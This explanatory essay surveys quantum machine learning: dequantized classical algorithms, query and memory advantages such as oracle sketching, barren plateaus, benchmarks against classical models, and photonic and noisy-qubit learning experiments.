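Later classical algorithms needed fewer queries. For a fixed accuracy and condition number (the spread of the singular values), the number of queries depends on ρ, the Frobenius norm divided by the largest singular value. Roughly, ρ² counts the strong patterns in the matrix. Quantum algorithms need about ρ queries and the best classical ones about ρ⁴. *The Quartic Gap Between Quantum and Dequantized Algorithms for Linear Algebra Is Tight* (Chakrabarti, Herman and colleagues, 2026) proves that in the worst case no classical algorithm with sample-and-query access can use far fewer than ρ⁴ queries. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol discovered the main result. The first proofs were hard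 even for experts to follow, so the researchers spent much of their time rewriting them.

The proof uses matrices with an n × n block of unknown signs. The entries in the block all have the same known size, so length-squared sampling gives no information about the signs, and each classical query reveals at most one of them. Much of the solution consists of numbers that each depend on all n² signs, so a classical algorithm has to read nearly all of them. A quantum computer can combine the signs by interference. For a block with a million rows, the classical algorithm needs about a trillion queries and the quantum one about a thousand, ignoring constants and logarithms.

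This is the best evidence so far that a substantial quantum speedup for dense linear algebra exists. But the query count leaves out the work of building the data structure. These matrices have on the order of ρ⁴ entries, so storing one takes about as many steps as the classical algorithm needs queries. The speedup would therefore help only someone who solved many different problems with the same stored matrix, on a machine with low-overhead QRAM. There is also no reason to think that the matrices in machine learning look like blocks of random signs.

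The classical algorithms have practical limits too. *Quantum-inspired algorithms in practice* (Arrazola, Delgado and colleagues, 2019) tested early versions on portfolio optimization and movie recommendations. The algorithms ran faster than their theoretical bounds suggested, but performed well only on very large matrices with low rank and a low condition number. So far they have been more useful for measuring quantum speedups than for replacing existing software.

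### Variational models and random Fourier features

Much research on present-day quantum hardware uses a different learning method, the variational model. This is a quantum circuit with adjustable gates, which a classical computer tunes to fit the data. The model needs no QRAM, so Tang's argument does not apply directly, but the model's mathematical form gives classical algorithms another way to compete with it.

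A typical variational circuit's output is a sum of waves in the input data. The data encoding fixes the waves' frequencies, and the adjustable gates influence their strengths. A circuit that encodes each of twenty features with a single one-qubit rotation can contain 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, frequencies, too many for a classical computer to fit easily. The random Fourier features method picks a manageable number of these frequencies at random and fits only those, using ordinary regression.

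Sweke, Recio-Armengol and colleagues (2025), in *Potential and limitations of random Fourier features for dequantizing quantum machine learning*, gave necessary and sufficient conditions for random Fourier features to match a variational quantum model on regression. The conditions involve the circuit, the problem and the distribution from which the frequencies are drawn. Roughly, the method must sample the important frequencies often enough. Designers can use the conditions to avoid circuits that this classical method could replace. A circuit it can't replace is still only a candidate for a quantum advantage, because another classical method might match it. *Towards Surrogate Based Dequantization of Quantum Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also points out that some guarantees for such classical methods limit a quantum learner's advantage without ruling one out.

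### What sampling cannot replace

Tang's techniques work only on low-rank matrices. For example, a billion-row identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, has a billion equally strong patterns, and no small sample of its rows represents the rest. The sampling methods therefore fail on sparse, high-rank matrices and do not remove HHL's speedup on them.

It is less clear that this helps machine learning. Arrazola and colleagues note that practical data sets are often sparse and high-rank, which seems to favour quantum algorithms. But HHL also needs a small condition number, which typical data sets don't have, according to Chia and colleagues.

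Classical sampling methods have other limits besides low rank. Tang's *An overview of quantum-inspired classical sampling* gives the example of applying a Hadamard gate to every qubit of a state with n amplitudes and then measuring. A quantum computer needs log₂ n gates for this, but a classical algorithm with sample-and-query access to the original vector must read a number of entries proportional to n, because every new amplitude depends on all the old ones.

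The quantum speedup for simulating physics also survives in practice. The matrix that describes a molecule's energy is sparse, has high rank and can be computed from a formula rather than read from stored data. Classical algorithms can estimate the lowest energy to a fixed precision ε if they have sample-and-query access to a good initial guess at the state. But *Tensor Network Formulation of Dequantized Algorithms for Ground State Energy Estimation* (2025) gives their overhead as 2^((k+8)/ε), where each term of the energy involves k qubits and the energies lie between −1 and 1. With k = 2 and ε = 0.1, this is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

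### The dispute over fair access

*Revisiting dequantization and quantum advantage in learning tasks* (Cotler, Huang and McClean, 2021) objects that sample-and-query access can give the classical computer too much power. Its example uses two vectors of 2ⁿ entries that are identical except for a minus sign on the first entry of one. A classical algorithm with sample-and-query access can tell them apart by reading the first entry of each. A quantum algorithm that receives only copies of the corresponding quantum states can hardly tell them apart. With n = 30, it would need over a hundred million copies of each to be right 90% of the time.

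A quantum computer can run any classical algorithm, so a classical algorithm can outperform it only by starting with better information. Cotler and colleagues therefore proposed giving the classical algorithm only information that a quantum computer could efficiently extract from copies of the input state, such as a record of measurements. Under this rule, quantum computers regain their exponential advantage in principal component analysis.

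The usual reply is that text, images and sales records arrive as stored numbers, which someone has to turn into quantum states. Gilyén and colleagues knew of no efficient way to do this that did not also let a classical computer sample and read the data easily. In the minus-sign problem, a quantum computer with access to the stored vector could simply read the first entry too. The objection does not apply to the result of Chakrabarti and colleagues, because both computers get the same stored input and the quantum one may query it in superposition.

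The reply is convincing for AI systems trained on ordinary recorded data, but it does not work for states that come straight from a physical experiment, because nobody has a list of their amplitudes to read. Tang had already conceded, in a paper on principal component analysis, that a classical algorithm on quantum data is not a well-defined point of comparison. *Quantum Computer Benchmarking* (2025) warns of "pseudo-dequantizations", in which the classical algorithm gets so much more access that it is solving a different problem.

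### 3-SAT and a moving classical baseline

Classical algorithms can also outperform quantum ones without any special access to data. The 3-SAT problem asks whether n true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of conditions, each requiring at least one of three variables to have a stated value. Many planning and scheduling problems translate into it. Checking every assignment takes 2ⁿ steps, and Grover's search reduces this to about 2^(n/2), or 10¹⁵ steps for 100 variables. Uwe Schöning's classical random-walk algorithm of 1999 takes about (4/3)ⁿ steps, or 3 × 10¹², which is fewer than plain Grover search. But a quantum computer can regain the advantage by applying Grover's method to the random walk, which reduces the count to about two million.

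In October 2026 AI systems removed that lead for large enough problems. Most theorists had believed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that 3-SAT needs exponential time. OpenAI released a machine-checked refutation by one of its models. Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another refutation, and an internal Claude model found the core algorithm with no human input. Here 2^o(n) means that the exponent grows more slowly than n. For large enough n, such an algorithm is faster than any method that takes c^n time for a fixed c > 1, including both of the quantum methods above.

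"Eventually" could mean only on very large problems. A hypothetical algorithm that took 2^(10n/log₂ n) steps would qualify, but it would beat plain Grover search only on problems with more than a million variables, which neither could solve in practice. Someone may also find a quantum speedup for the new algorithms.

Grover's speedup for unstructured search is unaffected, because an algorithm can get information about the problem only by testing candidates. In 3-SAT, an algorithm can also use the conditions in the formula to rule out candidates without testing each one.

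## A proved memory advantage on classical data

Tang's classical algorithms match many quantum ones because both kinds of computer start with the same stored data. That argument doesn't apply when the data set is too large to store. In *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data*, Haimeng Zhao and colleagues consider a computer that receives one random record at a time and discards it before the next arrives. They prove that for some standard machine-learning tasks, a quantum computer then needs exponentially less memory than any classical computer that receives the same number of records. The proof doesn't rely on any unproved assumptions, and the records are ordinary classical data. But the method saves memory rather than time, and it has to receive the data many times over.

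### Quantum oracle sketching

Most quantum learning algorithms use an operation called an oracle to look up data in superposition. A QRAM would provide this oracle by storing the whole data set. Quantum oracle sketching instead builds an approximate oracle from data records that the computer discards after processing.

In the simplest case, there are N items, each labelled 0 or 1, and the oracle must flip the sign of every amplitude whose item is labelled 1. Amplitudes are complex numbers, so rotating one by 180 degrees flips its sign, and the method does this rotation in many small steps.

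1. A random record arrives, giving an item and its label.
2. If the label is 1, the computer turns that item's amplitude by 180 × N/M degrees, where M is the number of records set aside for the query. If the label is 0, it does nothing.
3. The computer discards the record and waits for the next one.
4. After M records, each item has come up about M/N times, so the amplitude of every item labelled 1 has turned by about 180 degrees.
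5. The quantum algorithm carries out its next step, then builds its next query from M fresh records.

The computer applies these turns directly to the state that the algorithm is working on, so it never stores the oracle either.

With 1,000 items and 100,000 records, each turn is 1.8 degrees and each item comes up about 100 times. That count typically varies by about 10, which leaves the final angle off by about 18 degrees. Averaged over the random records, the effect of these errors on the algorithm's state is proportional to their square, so it shrinks in proportion to N/M, the ratio of items to records.

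Random operations usually corrupt a quantum state faster than this. In general the error would be of order N²/M, so a single query would need about N² records, which would remove any advantage. Here each turn affects only one item's amplitude, so the errors for different items do not compound.

If an algorithm makes Q queries and its total error must stay below ε, each query can have an error of only ε/Q. Each query then takes about NQ/ε records, and the whole run takes about NQ²/ε. Making ten times as many queries therefore takes a hundred times as many records. Zhao and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this quadratic growth. They also extend the method to vectors, sparse matrices and correlated data. If the stream tends to repeat each record R times within a short period, the algorithm needs R times as many records.

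### Classical shadows

In the classification task, each item has D features, such as the words in a film review, and a label, such as positive or negative. A linear classifier gives every feature a weight and predicts the label from the sign of the weighted sum. A quantum algorithm related to HHL uses the sketched oracles to prepare a state whose amplitudes are proportional to the weights. Reading out all D weights would take far too many runs.

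Classical shadows avoid this. The quantum computer prepares the state many times. Each time, it applies a random circuit from a family that classical computers can simulate easily, measures the qubits, and records the circuit and the result. A classical computer can later use these records to estimate how strongly the state overlaps with many other states. The number of measurements grows only logarithmically with the number of estimates, but it also grows with the inverse square of the allowed error.

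An ordinary shadow would give the size of the overlap between the weights and a new review but not its sign, which is the predicted label. Zhao and colleagues recover the sign by putting the weight state in superposition with a fixed reference state. If the overlap is a, the shadow then estimates two probabilities, ((1 + a)/2)² and ((1 − a)/2)², whose difference is a. For a = −0.2 they are 0.16 and 0.36, so the difference is −0.2 and the review is predicted to be negative.

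The finished model is a short list of measurement records, and it runs on an ordinary computer. It gives approximate answers, and only for items that have few nonzero features and aren't too close to the boundary between the two labels. It can't reproduce the D weights, so it doesn't violate Holevo's bound.

Making the model reusable takes many copies of the state, and therefore many more records. *Four Ways to Stream* (Voronova, 2026) proves a related limit for a problem about matching pairs of bits. In that problem, over a wide range of m, answering m questions from a single quantum message takes a number of qubits proportional to m, because each measurement uses up the state.

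### The three theorems

In each theorem the quantum computer's memory is polylogarithmic, meaning it grows as a fixed power of log N or log D. The table leaves out logarithmic factors in the number of records. The exponent 0.99 can be replaced by any constant below 1.

| Task | Required output | Records used | Insufficient classical memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system with N unknowns | One summary of the solution | N | N^0.99 |
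| Classification of N items with D features | Labels of new items | N | D^0.99 |
| Dimension reduction for N items with D features | Position of new items along the direction of greatest variation | N | D^0.99 |

For a trillion features, D^0.99 is about 760 billion, while the square of log₂ D is 1,600.

The theorems still require two of Aaronson's four conditions for HHL, that the matrix be sparse and that it be well-conditioned. For classification, the condition number can be taken after regularization, a standard adjustment that penalizes large weights. Dimension reduction also needs a good initial guess at the direction of greatest variation. If the guess overlaps with the true direction by only about D^(−1/4), the quantum computer needs about N√D records and the classical memory bound falls to about √D.

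Zhao and colleagues prove a second version of each theorem for data that change over time while the underlying answer stays nearly fixed. A classical computer with too little memory can make up for it only by processing a superpolynomial number of records. The quantum computer therefore has an advantage in time as well, but only over classical computers that lack the memory.

The proof of the classical limit starts from Forrelation, the problem of deciding whether one hidden function resembles the Fourier transform of another. A quantum computer needs a constant number of queries, while a classical one needs nearly N. Zhao and colleagues split each hidden value into two strings, neither of which is useful alone, and deliver the strings in separate blocks of about N records. A classical computer has to keep information about one string in memory until the other arrives.

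If a classical computer has S bits of memory and sees M records, it crosses about M/N block boundaries and carries at most SM/N bits across them. It needs to carry roughly Q_C bits, where Q_C is the number of classical queries, so MS must be at least about NQ_C. The quantum computer uses about NQ² records. With the same number of records, a classical computer therefore needs at least about Q_C/Q² bits of memory. The last step encodes the quantum circuit for Forrelation in a linear system or a classifier, much as Harrow and colleagues encoded quantum circuits in systems of equations.

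This argument depends only on the number of bits carried between blocks, however much computation is used. It would hold even if classical computers could efficiently simulate quantum ones, so it needs no assumption such as the hardness of factoring.

Dequantization does not remove the advantage, because Tang's algorithms need a stored tree of the data, and the classical computer lacks the memory to hold it. Zhao and colleagues suggest that recommendation systems, whose exponential quantum speedup was removed by Tang's work, might still have an exponential quantum advantage in memory. This would require a query gap larger than quadratic, and the quartic gap that Chakrabarti and colleagues proved is a candidate. But such gaps are uncommon. The newsletter article *Quantum advantage on classical data* notes that two of Zhao's co-authors had earlier listed every known problem with a gap larger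 than quadratic on average inputs, and the list fit in one table.

### Hard instances and the order of the data

The proof of the classical memory limit uses specially constructed data sets, and no one has proved that film reviews are equally hard. Zhao and colleagues reply that their quantum algorithm works on every data set that meets the conditions, so a classical algorithm with the same guarantee must handle the hard cases too. This is a fair comparison of general-purpose algorithms, but someone with one particular data set needs only a method that works on it, and that method could use much less memory.

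The advantage also depends on the order of the records. An earlier quantum memory advantage, for a problem about graphs, relied on a stream with all the data before the questions. Voronova explains that when the order is random, a question soon arrives, and a classical computer can store it and wait for the data it concerns. Zhao and colleagues' proof allows random sampling within blocks. But Bouland, Ding and Jain (2026), in *Exponential quantum space advantage in random data streams*, point out that the blocks need a particular structure, so the proof does not cover independent or fully shuffled records.

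Bouland and colleagues prove an exponential quantum memory advantage for fully shuffled data on a different problem. A random function marks each possible symbol at each position with 0 or 1, and the computer must find a codeword of an error-correcting code whose symbols are all marked 1. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra produced the first sketch of the proof that the problem is hard for classical computers. A quantum memory advantage therefore does not require conveniently ordered data, but this problem has no obvious connection to machine learning.

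### Film reviews and single-cell RNA

Zhao and colleagues estimated the memory saving on film reviews from the Internet Movie Database and on measurements of gene activity in blood cells. They report that fewer than 60 logical qubits could replace classical memories roughly 10,000 to a million times larger. The saving is largest compared with methods that store the whole data set, including quantum algorithms that use QRAM. It is smallest compared with classical streaming methods, which also discard each record but keep a list of weights.

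The researchers computed the exact linear solution on an ordinary computer and took its accuracy as the quantum result, because the theory guarantees that the quantum algorithm reaches that solution if it gets enough records. They did not run or simulate the quantum circuits, and they calculated the number of qubits from a formula. For classification it is 2⌈log₂(N + 2D)⌉ + ⌈log₂(s + 1)⌉ + 3, where s is the largest number of nonzero entries in any row or column and the brackets mean rounding up. For 50,000 reviews with 100,000 features, where the most common word appears in 30,000 reviews, this gives 54 qubits.

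That common word is a much bigger problem for the number of records. The classification theorem's upper bound on records grows with s⁷, which is about 2 × 10³¹ in this example. The bound is roughly N only when s is very small, so common words would have to be removed from text.

The size of the memory saving also depends on how closely the classical method must match the full accuracy. The smallest classical memory that could match the quantum algorithm is reported only as more than 10,000 stored numbers on three data sets and more than 2,000 on a fourth, used to predict whether chemical compounds bind to a protein. Those minimums are about 170 and 30 times the number of qubits. The saving reaches four orders of magnitude only when the classical method must match the full accuracy closely.

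*Quantum advantage on classical data* objects that the comparison uses general-purpose methods rather than ones tuned to each data set. Zhao and colleagues also tested two more sophisticated streaming methods, which track the most important features exactly. These methods improved accuracy by up to 7 percentage points at intermediate memory sizes but by at most 0.2 points at the largest. The researchers left methods designed for particular data sets to future work.

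All these classical memories are small in absolute terms. Ten thousand numbers take up 40 kilobytes at four bytes each, and even a memory a million times larger than 60 numbers takes up only 240 megabytes, which is less than a phone has. The saving would matter only for far larger data sets, which would also take much longer to process.

### Records and running time

This estimate is only an illustration because it sets every constant in the formula NQ²/ε to one. With a billion items, 100 queries and an allowed error of 10%, a single run needs 10¹⁴ records, so each item must appear about 100,000 times. At one record per microsecond, the run takes a little over three years, and the computer must protect its quantum state from errors the whole time.

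A classical computer with 4 gigabytes of memory could store a billion weights. Reading at the same rate, it would finish one pass through the data in 17 minutes. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, classical streaming methods settled within tens of passes, and thirty passes would take about eight hours.

One quantum run is usually not enough to predict a label, because the computer has to estimate a probability from repeated measurements. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, an item very close to the boundary, with a margin of 10⁻⁴, would require on the order of 10⁸ passes through the data. They acknowledge that a simple estimate from their bounds gives "impractical sample counts on real-world datasets", but reply that the bounds describe the worst case, that a correct label may not need an accurate oracle, and that only a simulation of the full circuit could settle the question. Many of the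 small turns can also be applied in any order, so a quantum computer might be able to apply them in parallel.

A small simulation supports the point about accuracy. In *Practical Considerations for Processing Massive Classical Data via Quantum Oracle Sketching*, Markidis (2026) tested the method on 32 artificial DNA sequences from four families. The task was to find a relative of each sequence by comparing how often short fragments occurred. With 8,192 random fragments, about half as many as the whole collection contains, the method found a relative 99% of the time, although its similarity scores still contained errors.

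The circuits were much less encouraging. In a smaller version on nine qubits, 1,024 records compiled to about a million two-qubit gates, because each record needs a gate that picks out one item from all the possible ones, and that gate takes many elementary operations. Combining repeated records reduced the count to 398,000 at best. Markidis prepared these circuits in advance because today's quantum computers generally can't accept new data during a computation. But storing the prepared circuit takes classical memory, so the proved advantage no longer applies.

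The theorems do not count the memory used by the source of the records. If the records come from repeated measurements of a physical system, such as the resistances in a power grid, nobody has to store them. But to supply a fixed collection of film reviews 100,000 times, someone must keep a copy. In that case the quantum computer saves working memory, but the reviews still have to be stored.

### Memory in AI training

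Zhao and colleagues present their result partly as a response to the "memory wall". They cite an estimate that large language models grew 410-fold every two years while memory capacity only doubled. Memory does limit AI training, but most of that memory holds the model rather than the data. A common training method uses about 16 bytes per weight to store the weight, its latest correction and some running averages. A model with 100 billion weights therefore needs about 1.6 terabytes, before counting intermediate results. Classical training already reads the training text from disk in small batches and discards each batch from memory after using it.

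Oracle sketching reduces the working memory for linear models. None of the theorems implies that a quantum computer could compress the weights of a neural network, which come from a long nonlinear training process. An independent preprint, *On the Optimality and Generalization of Quantum Oracle Sketching* (2026), proposes extending the method to some nonlinear classifiers using random Fourier features, but these are still far from a transformer. Processing the data would also take too long. If each of ten trillion tokens counted as an item, the illustrative formula with the same number of queries and allowed error would give 10¹⁸ records, which would take about 32,000 years at one per microsecond.

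Zhao accepts this limit in Quantum Frontiers' *Unleashing the Advantage of Quantum AI*, writing that the results "do not yet imply immediate utility" for large language models. He compares quantum AI today to machine learning before deep learning, when researchers relied on methods they could analyse because they lacked the computing power to experiment freely. The comparison is a reasonable motive for research but not evidence that a similar breakthrough will follow. He also writes that 300 logical qubits could outperform a classical computer built from every atom in the observable universe, but that this would require a data set and a processing time on that scale.

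The method is better suited to a scientific instrument that produces more data than anyone can store. Quantum Frontiers gives the example of the Large Hadron Collider, which generates petabytes of data per hour and keeps perhaps one event in 100,000. Physicists would have to group the events into recurring categories, because sketching works only if each item appears many times. The quantum computer would also have to process the data as fast as it arrives, which is about 280 kilobytes every microsecond at just one petabyte per hour.

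## Experiments with quantum learning on ordinary and quantum data

HHL and oracle sketching need error-corrected machines larger than any yet built, so researchers currently test quantum learning with smaller models. An ordinary computer can simulate these up to a few dozen qubits. The smaller models have mostly done no better than standard classical methods on images, medical records and other ordinary data, and often worse. Experiments on quantum data have gone much better. One needed hundreds of billions of times fewer samples than a conventional method, though its task had little to do with today's AI.

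### Variational circuits and quantum kernels

A variational circuit first encodes the input in a quantum state, usually by rotating each qubit through an angle that depends on one of the input's numbers. Gates with adjustable angles then change the state, and a measurement gives the prediction.

With one qubit, one input x and one adjustable angle θ, the rotations by x and θ add up, so the probability of measuring 0 is cos²((x + θ)/2). The model's output is this probability minus the probability of measuring 1, which equals cos(x + θ). Estimating it to within 0.01 takes about 10,000 runs, because each run yields only one bit. Larger circuits produce sums of many such waves, which is why random Fourier features can compete with them.

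To find how the output changes with θ, the ordinary computer that trains the circuit runs it at θ + 90° and θ − 90° and takes half the difference. The result is −sin(x + θ), the exact slope. Each adjustable angle needs its own pair of settings, so a circuit with a million angles would need two million settings, each run thousands of times, for one training step on one example. A classical network gets the slopes for all its weights from a single backward pass.

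A quantum kernel method does more of the computation classically. The quantum computer encodes two inputs and estimates their similarity as the squared overlap of their states, which for one qubit is cos²((x − x′)/2). A classical support vector machine then uses these similarities to draw a boundary between the classes. This training is reliable because any local optimum is also a global one, but it needs an overlap for every pair of examples, which means about 500,000 pairs for a thousand examples and about 500 billion for a million.

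The kernel for the discrete logarithm problem had Shor's algorithm built into its encoding. Kernels for ordinary data use generic rotations, and their success depends heavily on which rotations are chosen. In *Comparative performance analysis of quantum feature maps for quantum kernel-based machine learning*, one encoding classified 90% of points correctly on a circular pattern and 70% on two interleaved crescents. Another scored 74% and 94% on the same patterns, and the study's own design scored 100% and 97%.

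### Barren plateaus

In many variational circuits, the gradients used for training shrink exponentially as the number of qubits grows, until measurement noise hides them and training stalls. Researchers call this a barren plateau.

In a simple case, each of n qubits has its own adjustable rotation, and the goal is to make them all read 0. The probability of success is a product of n factors, each of which averages one half over random angles. With 30 qubits, a random starting point succeeds on average about once in a billion runs. Nearly every run fails both before and after a small change to any angle, so the results don't show which way to turn it.

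Scoring the fraction of qubits that read 0 is an easy fix for this case, but it doesn't work for deep circuits that entangle all the qubits thoroughly. From a random start, a typical slope in such a circuit is of order 1/√(2ⁿ), or about 3 × 10⁻⁸ for 50 qubits. Distinguishing it from zero would take about 10¹⁵ runs, or 36 years at one per microsecond. Classical networks can have tiny slopes too, but a classical computer calculates them directly and can rescale them, while a quantum computer has to estimate them from random outcomes.

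Shallow circuits, circuits that respect a symmetry of the problem, and well-chosen starting angles can all avoid barren plateaus. But Tomašev, McClean and Bausch (2026) warn in *The Virtuous Cycle of Quantum-Classical Machine Learning* that some models that are easy to train are also easier for classical computers to simulate. They cite an exception to this trade-off, a generative model (one that produces new samples) that researchers have proved is trainable and has an advantage over classical computers.

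Kernels have a similar problem. If 30 qubits each encode one unrelated feature, two random inputs have an average overlap of about one in a billion. Every pair of inputs then looks equally different to the classifier, so it can't generalise. Hur lets a classical neural network choose the rotation angles before the encoding. On handwritten digits, this made the overlaps vary more, but it also restricted the states the encoding could produce and moved part of the learning into the classical network.

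### Benchmarks on ordinary data

For years, published results looked much more favorable to quantum models than this. In *Better than classical?*, Bowles, Ahmed and Schuld (2024) collected 55 quantum machine learning papers with the word "outperform" in their title or abstract. About 40% claimed that a quantum model had beaten a classical one, and only three found that it had not.

Bowles and colleagues then ran their own comparison, simulating 12 influential quantum models, with up to 18 qubits, on 160 small datasets from six kinds of classification task. Standard classical models did better overall. Removing the entanglement from a quantum model often left its accuracy unchanged or improved it. Circuits without entanglement are easy to simulate, so the quantum part was probably not what made these models work. Almost all the quantum models did particularly badly on the simplest task, where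 a flat boundary separates the two classes.

Selective publication could explain much of the disagreement with earlier papers. Bowles and colleagues imagined 100 researchers who each try 20 quantum models and publish only the best, next to one classical model. If quantum models really average 55% accuracy and classical ones 65%, the published averages would be 74% for quantum models and 65% for classical ones, even if nobody cheats.

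Newer studies have mostly confirmed the 2024 result. In *Scientific Reports* in December 2025, Sheoran and colleagues compared several classical models with three quantum ones on five datasets, and tested the effects of noise and unbalanced classes. *Quantum Machine Learning in 2026* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, scored best on three datasets, a random forest, which combines many decision trees, on the fourth, and a quantum support vector machine on the fifth. The variational classifier scored 14 to 23% on wine data with three classes and below 50% on both two-class tasks. Random guessing would do about as well or better, so the classifier's training had probably failed.

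Comparing a quantum model with only one weak classical model can also make the quantum model look good. Purba, Al Mamun and colleagues (2026), in *No Quantum Advantage Without Structure*, ran more than 23,000 simulations of two-qubit models on eight patterns of points in a square. On a checkerboard pattern, the quantum kernel classified 90.3% of points correctly, while a classical support vector machine with default settings classified 70.4% correctly. An ordinary neural network with 100 hidden units scored 96.7%. The neural network also won by 5.8 percentage points on a yin-yang pattern, and the best quantum and classical scores were practically equal on the other six patterns.

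The same researchers replaced the last stage of a seizure-detection network with a four-qubit kernel. The share of seizures detected fell from 38% to 11%, and false alarms rose from about 4 to 41 a day. The comparison was uneven because the kernel used four numbers per recording instead of 512 and learned from only 256 of the roughly 400,000 recordings available. The sample was small because the kernel has to compare every pair of recordings, which takes a lot of computation.

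*PerioTwin-DeltaCRED*, a study of how patients respond to gum disease treatment, helps show how much such cuts matter. It scored models by the chance that they rank a randomly chosen positive case above a negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. The best quantum model used six summary features and scored 0.633. Classical models scored between 0.58 and 0.66 with the same six features, and the best one scored 0.692 with all the features. Much of the quantum model's deficit therefore came from fitting the data onto a few qubits. *Quantum AI in Speech Emotion Recognition* found a far wider gap. Its best quantum classifier reached 43.0% accuracy, while a classical neural network reached 73.9%.

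The most interesting result in the other direction is a test on bond-trading data that the bank HSBC and IBM published in September 2025. Features from a quantum processor improved classical models' scores by up to 34% in relative terms. But Ivezic notes that the improvement disappeared in a noiseless simulation of the same circuits. Nobody has explained why noise should help, and the experiment didn't rule out that random features from an ordinary computer would do the same. I would wait for a replication before counting it as a quantum advantage.

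### Limits of small tests

A state of 18 qubits has 262,144 amplitudes, which a laptop can store easily. A model that small can't offer a useful speedup, so the benchmarks instead test whether the patterns quantum circuits tend to learn are common in ordinary data. So far there is little sign that these patterns are common.

The datasets make even this hard to judge. The standard images of handwritten digits have 784 pixels, too many for most simulations. Bowles and colleagues cite a finding that shrinking them to 4 × 4 pixels makes 70% of the test images identical to images in the training set. Medical datasets can be too easy. *A Robustness-Oriented Quantum–Classical Hybrid Machine Learning Pipeline for Breast Cancer Diagnosis* points out that modern classical models already score close to the maximum on the usual ones, which leaves a quantum model little room to do better. Jiang and Otten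 (2025) developed a quantum kernel method for eight larger real-world datasets because most earlier tests had used artificial data or data with few features.

None of this rules out a useful quantum model with hundreds of logical qubits. Neural networks also looked unimpressive on some tasks until researchers made them much larger, but they stayed trainable as they grew. A variational circuit that trains well on ten qubits may be on a barren plateau at fifty. Results on a few qubits are therefore weak evidence about large models, though bad results are slightly stronger evidence than good ones.

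### Quantum memory and joint measurements

A quantum state taken directly from an experiment is different, because measuring it too early can destroy the information that the learner needs.

Suppose an unknown device does one of four things to a qubit: it leaves the qubit alone, swaps 0 and 1, reverses the sign of the amplitude for 1, or makes both changes. Measuring one qubit yields at most one bit, so sending a qubit through the device on its own can't identify which action occurred. But an experimenter can prepare two qubits in the entangled state (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2, send the first through the device and keep the second in a quantum memory. Each action then leaves the pair in a different, perfectly distinguishable state, and a joint measurement called a Bell measurement identifies the action. Measuring the two qubits separately could reveal the swap or the sign change, but not both.

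For one qubit, this saves only a few repetitions. For a process that acts on many qubits together, the uncertainty can compound with each additional qubit if there is no memory, so the number of samples needed can grow exponentially. Tomašev and colleagues note that more classical computing can't remove these proved advantages, because the early measurements never recorded the missing information. In the benchmarks on ordinary data, by contrast, quantum and classical models start from the same numbers.

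Converting ordinary data into quantum states doesn't create the same advantage. Quantum models do relatively well on the *MNISQ* dataset, which stores images as quantum circuits. But they receive the states those circuits produce, while the classical models receive written descriptions of the circuits, so the two kinds of model are solving different learning problems.

### The 100-mode optical experiment

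The largest reported saving comes from an experiment with light, published in *Science* in September 2025. The uncertainty principle prevents anyone from measuring two properties of a light pulse, roughly its amplitude and its phase, exactly at the same time. In *Quantum learning advantage on a scalable photonic platform*, Liu, Brunel and colleagues (2025) applied random, correlated shifts to both properties across up to 120 successive pulses, or modes. The task was to learn the fine details of the shifts' probability distribution, but the natural noise of ordinary laser light blurs those details.

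The researchers used pairs of entangled beams whose noise is correlated, so that the difference between their amplitudes and the sum of their phases both stay nearly fixed. They sent one beam through the process, kept the other as the memory, and measured the two jointly. Changes in that difference and sum then came mostly from the process. The entanglement was imperfect, so about a third of the noise remained.

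That was enough to learn a 100-mode process from about 10 million samples, which take around 15 minutes to collect. The researchers estimate that without entanglement, it would take 7.3 × 10¹⁸ samples and more than 20 million years. The figure of 11.8 orders of magnitude comes from this comparison. Nobody could run an experiment that long, so the estimate extrapolates from tests with fewer modes, and it applies to one specific method without entanglement.

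In a second test, the experimenter measures an unknown process, learns only afterwards where a certain feature might be, and must say whether the process has it. With 120 modes and 100,000 samples, the entangled method was right 56% of the time. The researchers proved that any method without entanglement would need at least 1.6 × 10¹⁴ samples to do as well, which is 9.2 orders of magnitude more. But 56% is not much better than a coin toss, so this ratio only compares the samples needed to reach a low level of accuracy.

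Even with entanglement, the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of modes if a fixed amount of noise remains, though the exponent shrinks roughly in proportion to the noise. As modes are added, the entangled method's advantage grows, but the task also becomes harder for it.

The experiment needed no programmable quantum computer. The "memory" was a second polarization of the same light, and the researchers created the shifts themselves. They suggest uses in gravitational-wave detection and dark matter searches, where the shifts would occur naturally. This would improve scientific instruments, but I see no direct way for it to improve chatbots.

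### Learning with tens of noisy qubits

Existing quantum processors may be able to solve a learning problem closer to ordinary classification. *Evidence of Quantum Machine Learning Advantage with Tens of Noisy Qubits* (Danaci, Patel and colleagues, 2026) studies states whose 2ⁿ amplitudes all have the same size but have hidden plus and minus signs. A hidden string α sorts the amplitudes into pairs, and for each new state the learner must name a pair and say whether its signs agree.

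With two qubits, the outcomes 00, 01, 10 and 11 might have the signs +, −, − and +. If α is 11, it pairs 00 with 11 and 01 with 10, and the signs agree in both pairs. If α is 01, it pairs 00 with 01 and 10 with 11, and the signs disagree in both.

A quantum learner can infer α from labelled examples and then choose a circuit in which the two amplitudes of each pair interfere. Without noise, this gives a correct answer from a single copy of a new state. The competing "measure-first" learner has to fix its measurements before it receives any labels. It can't determine in advance which pairs will matter, so it has to record information about all the signs, and the number of copies it needs grows exponentially.

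Danaci and colleagues added realistic errors to both the states and the quantum computer. For one set of conditions, with errors affecting 5% of the input qubits and a million copies per second, they estimate that the measure-first learner would need days of measurements to come within one percentage point of the quantum learner at 30 qubits, and years at 40. Some kinds of noise increased the quantum learner's advantage because they harmed the measure-first learner more.

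These figures are predictions from simulations of quantum circuits with up to 22 qubits, extrapolated to larger sizes. The researchers compared the quantum learner only with methods that measure one copy at a time. Many of the best cases use strings α with only half their bits set to 1, for which the theoretical guarantee may not hold. A real test would require preparing the random-sign states reliably, which is still difficult. The researchers call the task "contrived", although they expect similar advantages on more natural quantum data.

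### Quantum computers as a source of training data

Quantum computers could also help AI by producing training data for neural networks that run entirely on classical computers. They could simulate molecules or materials that classical methods handle badly, and the networks could learn from the results. Readout is less of a problem here because a training example may need only a few numbers, such as a molecule's energy.

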